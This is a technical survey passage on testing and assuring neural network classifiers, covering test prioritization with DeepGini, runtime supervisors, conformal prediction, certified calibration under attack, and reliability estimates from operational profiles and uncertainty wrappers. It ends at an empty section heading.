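A deployed system can collect far more inputs than people can label. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, propose labelling first the inputs that the network is most likely to have misclassified. Their score is

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

DeepGini is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities would differ. It is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. The table shows DeepGini and the three softmax scores for four inputs from Feng and colleagues' example. The first two softmax scores are subtracted from 1 so that higher values mean more uncertainty.

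| Input | Softmax output | DeepGini | 1 − largest value | 1 − gap | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.52 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.49 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.92 |

All four scores rank the inputs in the same order. This always happens with two labels, because each score falls as the largest p rises. With more labels the orders can differ, but usually only slightly.

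Researchers compare such orders by their average percentage of faults detected (APFD). As a person labels inputs in the given order, the share of misclassified inputs found so far rises from 0 to 100%, and the APFD is the average height of that curve. A random order gives about 50%. Feng and colleagues rescaled the measure so that the best possible order scores 1. On a small network for handwritten digits, DeepGini scored 0.984 in under half a second. The rival methods ranked inputs by neuron coverage, putting first those that activate many neurons, or neurons that earlier tests left inactive. None scored above 0.66, and one scored 0.023, close to the worst possible order.

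Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with their own code, using 39 methods and 100 separately trained networks for each of four tasks. Their test data included inputs with realistic faults, such as noise, blur and typing errors, instead of the images altered by attacks that Feng and colleagues had added. Attacks usually change an image only just enough to flip the label, so the correct label keeps a high p and DeepGini detects the image easily. The table shows the APFD for seven of the methods and the time each took to rank a set of digits.

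| Method | Digits | Digits, partly corrupted | Colour photographs | Film reviews | Time (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Softmax confidence | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Gap between the top two | 98.2% | 88.6% | 70.6% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Softmax entropy | 98.2% | 87.3% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 200 runs | 97.4% | 90.6% | not tested | 60.4% | 221 s |
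| Distance to training data | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 56.9% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 60.1% | 53 s |

Weiss and Tonella's replication confirmed that DeepGini beats neuron coverage by a wide margin but found no significant difference between DeepGini and plain softmax confidence. The four softmax scores match exactly on film reviews because the network has only two labels. Monte Carlo dropout did better on corrupted digits but much worse on film reviews, and it took about 200 times as much computation.

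Retraining the network on the selected inputs gave a smaller benefit. On a partly corrupted set of clothing images, retraining on randomly chosen inputs gave an accuracy of 75.2%. Choosing inputs by DeepGini added 1.3 percentage points, and choosing them by softmax confidence added 1.4. On uncorrupted inputs, no uncertainty score added more than 0.3 points.

Labelling the most uncertain inputs first also makes the sample unrepresentative. If a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 inputs and 40 of those are among the 100 most uncertain, a tester who labels only these 100 will see a failure rate of 40%, although the true rate is 5%. The network assigned higher confidence to its other ten wrong answers, so a tester who works down the list will find them late or not at all.

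### Rejecting uncertain inputs in use

A supervisor is a program that computes an uncertainty score for every input at runtime and rejects the network's answer if the score is above a threshold. The system then does something safer, such as stopping a self-driving car or asking a person. A false alarm occurs when the supervisor rejects a correct answer.

Developers cannot tune the threshold on the inputs that the network will get wrong, because they do not know in advance what unexpected inputs will look like. The supervisor study by Weiss and Tonella therefore sets it using only correct answers:

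1. Run the network on a labelled validation set and keep the inputs it classifies correctly, say 960 out of 1,000.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 10%.
3. Sort the 960 uncertainty scores and set the threshold so that 96 of them lie above it.

This is nearly the same calculation as the conformal threshold, and it controls the false-alarm rate in the same way for new inputs from the same distribution. It doesn't control how many wrong answers get through, so the supervisor might reject 35 of the 40 errors in the validation set or only five.

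Weiss and Tonella tested supervisors on four image tasks, using both normal and corrupted images. The table shows the results for softmax confidence at a false-alarm rate of about 10% on normal data. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Task | Normal images: accuracy without → with supervisor | Share accepted | Corrupted images: accuracy without → with supervisor | Share accepted | Correct answers rejected, corrupted images |
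|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% → 99% | 88% | 74% → 96% | 48% | 38% |
| Traffic signs | 81% → 97% | 75% | 79% → 97% | 70% | 14% |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 82% → 90% | 80% | 82% → 89% | 81% | 12% |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories | 74% → 84% | 79% | 50% → 75% | 54% | 19% |

In every case, accuracy was higher on the images the supervisor accepted than on all images. On corrupted digits, the error rate fell from 26% among all answers to 4% among accepted ones. But the supervisor rejected more than half of those images, including 38% of the correct answers, nearly four times the false-alarm rate the threshold was set to allow. On corrupted photographs with 1,000 categories, a quarter of the accepted answers were still wrong. Corruption hardly affected accuracy on the ten-category photographs, so that row gives little evidence of how the supervisor copes with unfamiliar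 data.

No score was best for every task and threshold. Ensembles ranked highest on average, partly because an ensemble is often more accurate than a single network even without a supervisor. On the three tasks for which Weiss and Tonella trained their own networks, softmax confidence and the gap score ranked ahead of every Monte Carlo dropout score on average. The variation ratio did well but needs many runs, because with only 20 it can take only multiples of 5%, which makes it hard to set a threshold that gives exactly the desired false-alarm rate.

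### probly and a newer comparison

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package that covers more methods than Uncertainty-Wizard and works with PyTorch, scikit-learn and Flax models. The user first transforms an existing model, for instance into an ensemble, and then chooses how to represent its uncertainty, such as with a set of labels, a distribution over forecasts, or a credal set, which is a set of plausible forecasts. The package then computes uncertainty scores, makes decisions such as rejecting an input, and evaluates the results. MCML reports that the accompanying benchmark compares about 20 methods.

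In one test, Hofman and colleagues rejected a growing share of ImageNet photographs, starting with the most uncertain, and measured accuracy on the rest. This resembles using a supervisor with an adjustable threshold. A single network with no added method was highly competitive, which agrees with Weiss and Tonella's 2021 and 2022 findings on simple scores and extends the comparison to more methods. The methods that did better used several different representations. Hofman and colleagues take this to suggest that building a good ensemble matters more than how the ensemble represents uncertainty.

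The result changed when they tested whether the scores could tell ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar images, such as close-ups of textures. Deep ensembles clearly beat the single network here. Evidential methods, which train one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty, were among the worst, and they did worse than the single network on the first task too. An ensemble is therefore most worth the extra computation where unfamiliar inputs are the main concern.

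In a third test, Hofman and colleagues repeatedly chose new training examples for the network. On two tabular datasets, no method beat selecting examples by the gap between the top two softmax values, and most did no better than random selection. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better, mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Even with randomly selected examples, they matched a single network that used the gap score.

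### Turning a score into a guarantee

An uncertainty score ranks inputs usefully, but a softmax confidence of 0.99 does not by itself guarantee any particular error rate. Weiss and Tonella warned in 2022 that softmax scores typically underestimate the probability of a fault and that adversarial examples easily make them misleading. An attacker who keeps changing an image after the predicted label flips can raise the confidence in the wrong label. Guaranteeing an error rate requires labelled data that was not used in training.

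Conformal prediction is one way to use calibration data. In its simplest form for classifiers, the score of a calibration input is 1 minus the softmax value of its correct label. If the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.75, the tool returns every label with a softmax value of at least 0.25. In the DeepGini example, that gives two labels for input D and one for input B. Badly calibrated softmax values make these sets larger, but the sets still contain the correct label for at least 90% of new inputs on average.

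The coverage target applies on average, not to each input. Hofman and colleagues tested four versions of the method on three datasets that record a distribution of labels for each input, for example because several people had labelled the same image. With a target of 90%, average coverage was between 86% and 92%, but only 61% to 81% of inputs had a set that contained at least 90% of that input's label distribution. The average does not show which inputs fell short.

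For a supervisor, the most important number is usually the error rate among accepted answers. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory that inspects products by camera and passes uncertain cases to a person, where fewer than one in 10,000 products may leave with a defect. Choosing a threshold cannot show that the system meets this requirement, but inspectors can test it with the zero-failure rule. If they check 29,956 randomly chosen accepted products and find no defects, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 accepted products is defective. The claim holds only while the threshold, the products and the camera stay the same.

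## Verifying the uncertainty a network reports

A supervisor uses softmax scores to decide which answers to accept, and conformal prediction turns these scores into sets of labels. If a small change to the input can move the scores, a wrong answer may pass the supervisor with high confidence, or the right label may drop out of the prediction set. Some verification methods therefore bound the network's confidence.

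### How far an attack can move confidence

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) attacked a standard ImageNet classifier without changing any of its predicted labels, so its accuracy stayed the same. Changing each colour value by at most 2/255 raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. The attack lowers the softmax value of the correct label, which makes right answers look less certain and may make wrong ones look more certain. Training on attacked images raised the calibration error before any attack to 9.0%, but the worst attack of the same size then raised it only to 13.5%.

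*Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes a worst-case attack that gives every wrong answer full confidence and every right answer the lowest confidence possible, without changing any answers. With ten labels, the winning label's confidence can be as low as 10%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would then have a calibration error of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91%.

### Requirements on expected confidence

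Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, verify that a network stays unsure about unfamiliar data, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. For every input x in a set around the unfamiliar image, and every label i, they require

E[softmaxᵢ(x)] ≤ p_max,

where E averages over the network's random weights or, with Monte Carlo dropout, over the neurons it switches off. The set can also contain distributions of inputs, which covers noise whose exact distribution is unknown. Unlike the probabilistic safety that Wicker and colleagues bound, this requirement concerns the average over draws of the weights.

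The two-input example shows why ordinary bounds are too loose to verify confidence averaged over dropout runs. The earlier classifier gives "above 1.5" a z value of f(x) − 1.5 and the other label a z value of 0. Suppose dropout switches off its only neuron in half of the runs. At the worst input, (1, 1), the confidence in "above 1.5" is 0.62 with the neuron on and 0.18 with it off, an average of 0.40. Bound propagation shows only that the neuron's output y lies between 0 and 2, which limits the confidence to 0.62. It therefore can't prove that the average is at most 0.5, although this is true.

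Berrada and colleagues close this gap with functional Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier λ assigns a price to every possible output y of a layer. For any λ, subtracting the price and adding it back gives

expected confidence ≤ (largest value of confidence − λ(y) over all y) + (largest expected λ(y) over all inputs).

In the example, let λ(y) = 0.22y. The confidence minus λ(y) is at most 0.18, which it reaches at y = 0 and y = 2. The expected output is at most 1 because the neuron is off half the time, so the expected value of λ(y) is at most 0.22. The two bounds sum to 0.40, which is the exact answer.

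A deep network has one such function for each layer, and the bound is a sum of separate maximisations, one per layer. A gradient method searches for the functions that make the sum smallest. Any choice of functions gives a valid bound if the tool solves the final maximisations exactly or bounds them from above, so a poor search only makes the bound looser. Berrada and colleagues prove that some choice of functions always gives the exact answer, but finding it is intractable in general, so most of their experiments use linear functions.

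The paper's small example contains an error. It bounds an average involving a normal variable truncated to lie between 0 and 1, and the bound falls from 1 to 0.37. The true value is 0.61, so the bound of 0.37 is invalid. The calculation uses the variable's mean before truncation. With the correct mean, a linear multiplier gives a valid bound of 0.66. The error does not affect the theorem.

### How much the multipliers can prove

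The main experiments use AUC to measure how well a confidence threshold separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. AUC is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives 50%. The guaranteed AUC uses proven upper bounds on the confidence of the unfamiliar images, while the attacked AUC uses the highest confidence that an attack found. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two.

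| Task and network | Largest change per pixel | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, multipliers | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits or letters, small Bayesian network | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Digits or letters, small Bayesian network | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Digits or letters, dropout network | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 photographs, largest dropout network | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

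The multipliers always improve on bound propagation, and on the largest network they added only 49 seconds to the 372 seconds it takes per image. However, a guaranteed AUC of 29.5% doesn't show that the detector is better than guessing, which scores 50%. Only the small Bayesian network has guarantees above 50%, for changes of up to 0.03.

Berrada and colleagues also checked whether the averaged prediction of each of six Bayesian networks for handwritten digits stays correct under small changes. On the network with one layer of 512 neurons, the share of images for which this was proved rose from 60.2% to 74.6%, while the time per image rose from 16 seconds to about 9 minutes. The weights of these 2020 networks hardly vary, as Batten and colleagues noted, so the networks are a weak test of a method for random weights.

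A third experiment used noise of at most 0.04 per pixel. Bounds based on that limit alone guaranteed an AUC of at least 5.4%. Adding an exponential term to the Lagrange multiplier, which accounts for the noise being independent across pixels, raised the guaranteed AUC to 23.2%.

The method needs bounded weights, so Berrada and colleagues cut off the normal distributions at three standard deviations. For networks with many weights, the guarantee therefore covers a slightly different network from the one with the full posterior. The last step also takes time proportional to 3ᵈ for d labels, which means about 59,000 cases for ten labels but far too many for ImageNet's 1,000.

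### Certified calibration

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so bounding each prediction's confidence is only a first step. Emde and colleagues start from randomised smoothing, which protects each image's label and can also bound its confidence above and below. They then ask how badly calibrated the set of predictions could become.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a classifier's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). A formula gives the worst-case score, which occurs when every right answer is at its lower confidence limit and every wrong answer is at its upper limit. For example, if a classifier gives one right and one wrong answer, both with confidence 0.7, and an attacker can move each confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, the Brier score can rise from 0.29 to at most 0.40.

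The expected calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on how predictions are grouped by confidence. Suppose a network makes one right and one wrong prediction, with an average confidence of 0.7, and an attacker can move each confidence anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. If one group covers that whole range, its accuracy is 0.5 and the error before the attack is 0.2. The worst attack moves both confidences to 0.8, which raises the error to 0.3. If the range is split into two groups at 0.7, the attacker can put the right prediction at 0.6 in one group and the wrong one at 0.8 in the other. The errors then no longer cancel, and the total is 0.6.

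Emde and colleagues estimate the worst-case calibration error with a mixed-integer program that chooses a group and a confidence for every prediction. They solve it approximately and may miss the worst combination, so the result is not a proven limit. For CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate was 10.9% at radius 0.05 and 56.4% at radius 1. Further training on inputs chosen to worsen calibration reduced the estimate at radius 1 to 47.1% with similar certified accuracy, but had only a marginal effect on ImageNet.

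### Prediction sets that survive an attacker

Robust conformal prediction enlarges prediction sets so that they keep their coverage when an attacker changes each input by up to a chosen distance ε. In the earlier example with 90% coverage, the set contained every label with a softmax value of at least 0.25. If "fox" has a value of 0.30 for a photograph of a fox, an attacker who lowers it to 0.20 removes the correct label from the set. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) presents VRCP, which uses a formal verifier to enlarge the sets and has two versions.

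The test-time version keeps the ordinary threshold. For each incoming image, the verifier computes an upper bound on each label's softmax value over all images within ε, and the robust set includes every label whose bound reaches 0.25. The original photograph is one of those images, so the bound for "fox" is at least 0.30. Any label in the original image's ordinary set is therefore in the altered image's robust set. Since the ordinary sets contain the right label for at least 90% of unaltered images, the robust sets contain it at least as often.

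The calibration-time version runs the verifier on the calibration images instead of on new images. For each calibration image, the verifier computes the lowest softmax value that any change within ε could give the correct label, and the threshold is set from these worst-case values. The worst-case value of a new image comes from the same distribution, so it passes the threshold with probability at least 90%, and no attack within ε can push the correct label's value below that worst case. This version doesn't need the verifier after calibration, but changing ε requires a new calibration, whereas the test-time version can use a different ε for each image.

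Either way, the attacker may know the network and the threshold. The usual limits of conformal prediction still apply, except that the images need to resemble the calibration images only before the attack.

### Coverage and set size

Jeary and colleagues compared VRCP with RSCP+, a method based on randomised smoothing. The earlier version, RSCP, averages each label's score over noisy copies of an image and adjusts the threshold for ε. Later researchers found that its guarantee did not account for the sampling error in that average, so RSCP+ adds safety margins. A variant, PTT, rescales the scores using another set of held-out images. Jeary and colleagues set a target coverage of 90% and applied a standard attack to each image, with ε = 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets.

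| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 labels: coverage, set size | CIFAR-100, 100 labels: coverage, set size | TinyImageNet, 200 labels: coverage, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| VRCP, test time | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
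| VRCP, calibration time | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

RSCP+ returned every label for every image, so its sets always contained the right label but gave no information. The size of PTT's sets depended heavily on which images were held out, and some splits still produced full sets. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, PTT's average set size is so uncertain that it may be no worse than VRCP's. VRCP's clear advantages are its smaller sets on CIFAR-10 and its consistency.

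The robust sets are large because the verifier's bounds are loose. If the verifier can only show that a label's softmax value stays below 0.4, the label must go into the set, even if the true maximum is 0.2. Coverage well above the 90% target suggests that this happens often, although a stronger attack might have lowered the coverage. If the bounds were loose enough for every label to reach the threshold, VRCP would also return full sets.

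The attacks in the table are also weak. They lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by at most about two points, while protecting against them roughly doubled or tripled the set size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.03 who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can change each by only a seventh of a brightness step. The protection matters more in a simulated game where networks predict a range for the agents' total reward. When each input could change by up to 0.04, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 74.5%. The test-time version of VRCP had 98.5% coverage, with ranges 1.7 times as wide.

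Verification took 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 image, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. Jeary and colleagues expect bounds on large networks to be too loose to be useful. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the union bound also makes the method hard to apply to segmentation.

### Robust sets for larger networks

One remedy is to use a network whose output provably changes slowly. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output moves by at most L times the distance its input moves. In the two-input example, L is √2. A confidence computed from two labels changes at most a quarter as fast as z, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the confidence by at most about 0.035. Bounding the scores then takes one multiplication instead of a verifier run.

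*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies this to networks built to have L = 1. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, a smoothing method, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds, and VRCP could not run at this scale. A list of 111 labels is still too long for most decisions. The method also needs specially built networks and, as tested, covers only straight-line distance.

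Massena and colleagues also keep the ordinary, smaller prediction sets and bound how far an attack could lower their coverage. On separate labelled images, they count how often the right label stays in the set under every change within ε, and from this count they compute a lower bound on coverage that holds for all ε at once. Using separate images avoids an overfitting error that they found in two earlier guarantees of this kind.

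Smoothing now takes less computation too. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) count how many noisy copies of an image give a label a score above a cut-off, instead of averaging the scores. Counts allow tighter confidence limits, so about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods needed thousands.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one noisy copy of the input because it applies Cohen and colleagues' formula, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), to the coverage itself. When the attack size d is half the noise level σ, calibrating for 96.3% coverage guarantees 90% under attack. This guarantee is an average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

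*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), by the same three researchers, compares how much computation it takes to certify a network's labels, but not its confidence in them. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, smoothing certified the correct label for 56% of images using 2,000 runs per image, while a method that needs one run certified 35% on a different network. The researchers propose a check that takes one run, though choosing the label still takes 50. They calibrate the check so that on average at most 5% of inputs pass it with a changed label.

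All these sets assume clean calibration data and small changes to the input. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a method by Scholten and Günnemann also covers tampering with the training data by combining models trained on separate parts of it. Other shifts have no natural distance measure. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models answered questions after seeing other models agree on a wrong answer, and coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%.

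## From test results to a failure rate in use

Random tests, conformal thresholds and supervisors all rely on data from one distribution, which often differs from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs a system receives in use. Users care about the failure rate under the operational profile. For instance, developers tend to collect images evenly across categories, while a road camera records some signs far more often than others. A tester can correct for this by dividing the inputs into groups, measuring the failure rate in each group, and weighting each rate by how often inputs from that group occur in use.

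### A reliability model built from cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea to classifiers. They divide the input space into m small cells and write the probability of misclassifying the next input as

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in operation falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. Their method has five steps:

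1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells slightly smaller, so that all inputs in a cell should share one correct label.
2. Estimate each Opᵢ with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability over every recorded input and adds up the bumps. The recordings need no labels.
3. Decide the correct label of each cell. If the cell contains labelled data points that agree, use their label. If they disagree, set λᵢ to 1. If the cell is empty, use the label that the network itself gives most often to random inputs from the cell.
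4. Run the network on random inputs from each cell to estimate λᵢ. For images, where errors inside a cell can be very rare, Zhao and colleagues use multi-level splitting.
5. Add up the products, and combine the errors of the separate estimates into one variance.

If the estimates are independent, each cell adds

λᵢ² × Var(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² × Var(λᵢ) + Var(Opᵢ) × Var(λᵢ)

to the variance of the total. The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the summed variance.

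### Three cells of the two-input example

Suppose the inputs in the two-input example are no longer uniformly distributed, and the tester has a log of 1,000 inputs from operation. The tester divides the square into three cells and runs the network on 200 inputs drawn uniformly at random from each cell.

| Cell | Logged inputs | Share of operation | Failures in 200 tests | Failure rate | Product |
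|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs above 0.5 | 40 | 0.04 | 104 | 0.52 | 0.0208 |
| Exactly one input above 0.5 | 360 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither input above 0.5 | 600 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 2.1%. If the inputs were uniform and independent, 1/16 of them would fall in the first cell and half of those would fail, giving a failure rate of 1/32, or about 3.1%.

Only the first cell contributes to the variance. Its share of 0.04 has a variance of 0.04 × 0.96/1,000 = 0.0000384, and its failure rate has a variance of 0.52 × 0.48/199 = 0.00125. The three terms of the formula are 0.0000104, 0.0000020 and 0.00000005. They sum to 0.0000124, which has a square root of 0.0035 and gives an upper limit of 2.8%.

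Most of this error comes from the log, not from the tests. A log of 100,000 inputs with the same proportions would lower the limit to 2.4% with no extra tests. This is the method's main practical advantage, because recording inputs usually costs much less than labelling them.

The example also shows a weakness in the variance formula. The two clean cells add nothing to the variance, because a sample without failures has no spread. But by the zero-failure rule, 200 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.8% at 97.5% confidence, and these two cells receive 96% of all inputs. If no test in any cell failed, the formula would give an upper limit of exactly zero, no matter how many tests were run. In this example the true failure rate in the two clean cells is zero, since the sum x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 1.5 in either cell, and a verifier can prove this almost instantly. Zhao and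 colleagues mention formal verification as another way to assess a cell. Where a verifier can prove only part of a cell safe, the tester could count the rest as failing.

### Results on five data sets

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which the task is to find an upper bound on the probability of misclassifying a random point in a square. They also used two synthetic datasets of the same kind, one with sparse and one with dense training data, and two standard image datasets. In the table, the unweighted average treats all cells as equally likely, so the difference between the last two columns shows the effect of the operational profile.

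| Data | Test error | Cells assessed | Unweighted average failure rate | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | All 62,500 | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | All 62,500 | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | All 250,000 | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 170,000 most visited | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23,000 most visited | 23.8% | 23.4% |

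On the Siemens data, the errors cluster around the boundary between the two labels. Inputs are also most common there, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%.

The gap between the first and last columns is harder to accept. The model assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test set does too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use, yet the model's figure is almost ten times lower on the sparse set. A likely cause is the treatment of empty cells, which are more common when data are sparse. The label for an empty cell is decided by a vote among the network's own predictions, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell is assigned a failure rate of zero there.

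The published upper limits also do not match the formula. For the Siemens data, the variance is 0.000004, so the limit should be about 0.9%. The reported limit is 0.4899%, which is the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance instead of its square root. The other two synthetic sets show the same pattern. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the limits are much too low.

### What breaks with many inputs

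The number of cells, like the number of PV's boxes, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (8 for digits and 16 for photographs) and can approximately rebuild the image from them. They divided the compressed space into cells, ranked the cells by how often inputs fall in them during operation, and assessed only the highest-ranked ones. At the reported 0.43 seconds per cell for digits and 6.74 for photographs, this takes about 20 and 43 hours respectively. They left out the variance for both image sets, so they give no upper limit for either estimate.

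They suggest assessing cells until the assessed cells cover, say, 99% of operation, and then counting every remaining input as a failure. This is safe, but the upper limit on the failure rate can then never fall below 1%.

Zhao and colleagues list several other assumptions that are difficult to defend:

- **The data follow the operational profile.** Developers often balance their training data on purpose, and may not yet know how people will use the system. A separate set of unlabelled recordings would solve this, but density estimation becomes unreliable and slow as the number of inputs grows.
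- **The estimates are independent.** Zhao and colleagues accept that this is hard to justify. On the Siemens data, the bumps used for density estimation had a width of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so neighbouring cells share nearly the same error. Treating such errors as independent lets them cancel out on paper, and the reported variance is then probably too small.
- **Inputs are uniform inside a cell.** Real variation, such as changing light, need not be.
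- **The network labels empty cells correctly on the whole.** This fails where the network is wrong across a whole region, which is exactly where a tester most needs to know.

They nonetheless doubt that any other reliability model for these classifiers achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

### Sampling regions instead of ranking them

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace the ranking with random sampling. They compress a data set, estimate the density at each compressed point, and rebuild an image from each point. Each rebuilt image is the center of a small region of altered images. They then pick k regions at random, measure the failure rate in each, and average these rates, weighted by density. They calculate the variance from the spread among the sampled regions.

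If the data set already follows the operational profile, weighting inputs by density counts their frequency twice, because common inputs already appear more often. Suppose 80% of images are of a common type with a failure rate of 1%, and 20% are of a rare type with a failure rate of 20%. The true failure rate is 4.8%. If both types cover equally large regions, the weights become 0.64 and 0.04 before normalization, and the estimate falls to 2.1%. The formula works as intended when the regions come from an evenly collected data set and the densities come from a separate log of operation.

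Dong and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, training on attacked images lowered the estimated failure rate on digits and CIFAR-10 but raised the ordinary test error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to 16.3%. The sampled regions allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. If such noise never occurs in use, the CIFAR-10 network with the better estimate could make almost twice as many mistakes as the other.

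Dong and colleagues also applied the model to the object detector of a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables, and to a ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For the underwater robot, they placed the failure rate in a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. A misclassified object can make the robot navigate erratically and come too close to a pipeline. Given a probability for each basic event, engineers can use the tree to calculate the probability of the accident. They can also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to the reliability the classifier needs. Dong and colleagues propose human divers and remote operators as the benchmark for a tolerable rate, but found little data on how often these people fail.

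### Uncertainty wrappers

Uncertainty wrappers, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, use far fewer groups and define them by conditions that people can name. A wrapper is a program that surrounds an existing model and treats it as a black box. It uses measured quality factors, such as rain or blur, rather than the network's own scores to estimate the probability that the current answer is wrong.

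According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), wrappers separate three causes of uncertainty: the fit of the model, the quality of the input, and use outside the intended scope. For input quality, a decision tree sorts inputs by their quality factors into final groups, called leaves. The developers then count the errors in each leaf on a second data set, which must represent the intended scope and must not have been used to shape the tree. From these counts they calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each leaf's error rate.

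Suppose the wrapper of a traffic-sign recogniser has three leaves and 3,000 calibration images.

| Leaf | Calibration images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image, little or no rain | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Sharp image, heavy rain | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Blurred image | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 11.9% |

For a blurred image, the wrapper reports an error probability of at most 11.9%, even if the network's softmax confidence is 0.99. Each of the three limits has its own 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence that all three are correct is about 86%. Reaching 95% for the whole table would require calculating each limit at 98.3% confidence.

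The scope check is a separate model. For traffic signs, it might compare the vehicle's GPS position with the region where the developers intended the system to work. A cautious way to combine the two results is to count every answer outside the scope as wrong. If the input lies within scope with probability s, and the leaf's limit is u, the combined limit is 1 − s(1 − u). With s = 0.99 and the best leaf's u of 0.3%, this gives 1.3%, so the 1% doubt about the scope adds more to the limit than the leaf does.

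The 2022 study addresses the problem of a tree's sharp boundaries. If the split between little and heavy rain is at 3 millimetres per hour, a change from 2.9 to 3.1 multiplies the reported limit by ten, although the image hardly changes. The limits are also averages over a leaf. A sticker on a sign raises the chance of error, but the wrapper cannot detect the sticker unless the developers included a factor for it.

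Choosing the factors takes knowledge of the application. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes wrappers for models that classify individual events in blood samples. The researchers considered five groups of quality factors. The basic variant describes only the measured markers of a single event. Three other factors (density, homogeneity and percentile) also account for the other events in the same sample, because a decision about a blood sample depends on many events. The researchers did not build a scope check, since all their samples came from the intended scope. For a deployed version, they suggest checking the usual range of marker values and patient information such as age.

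### When the operational profile shifts

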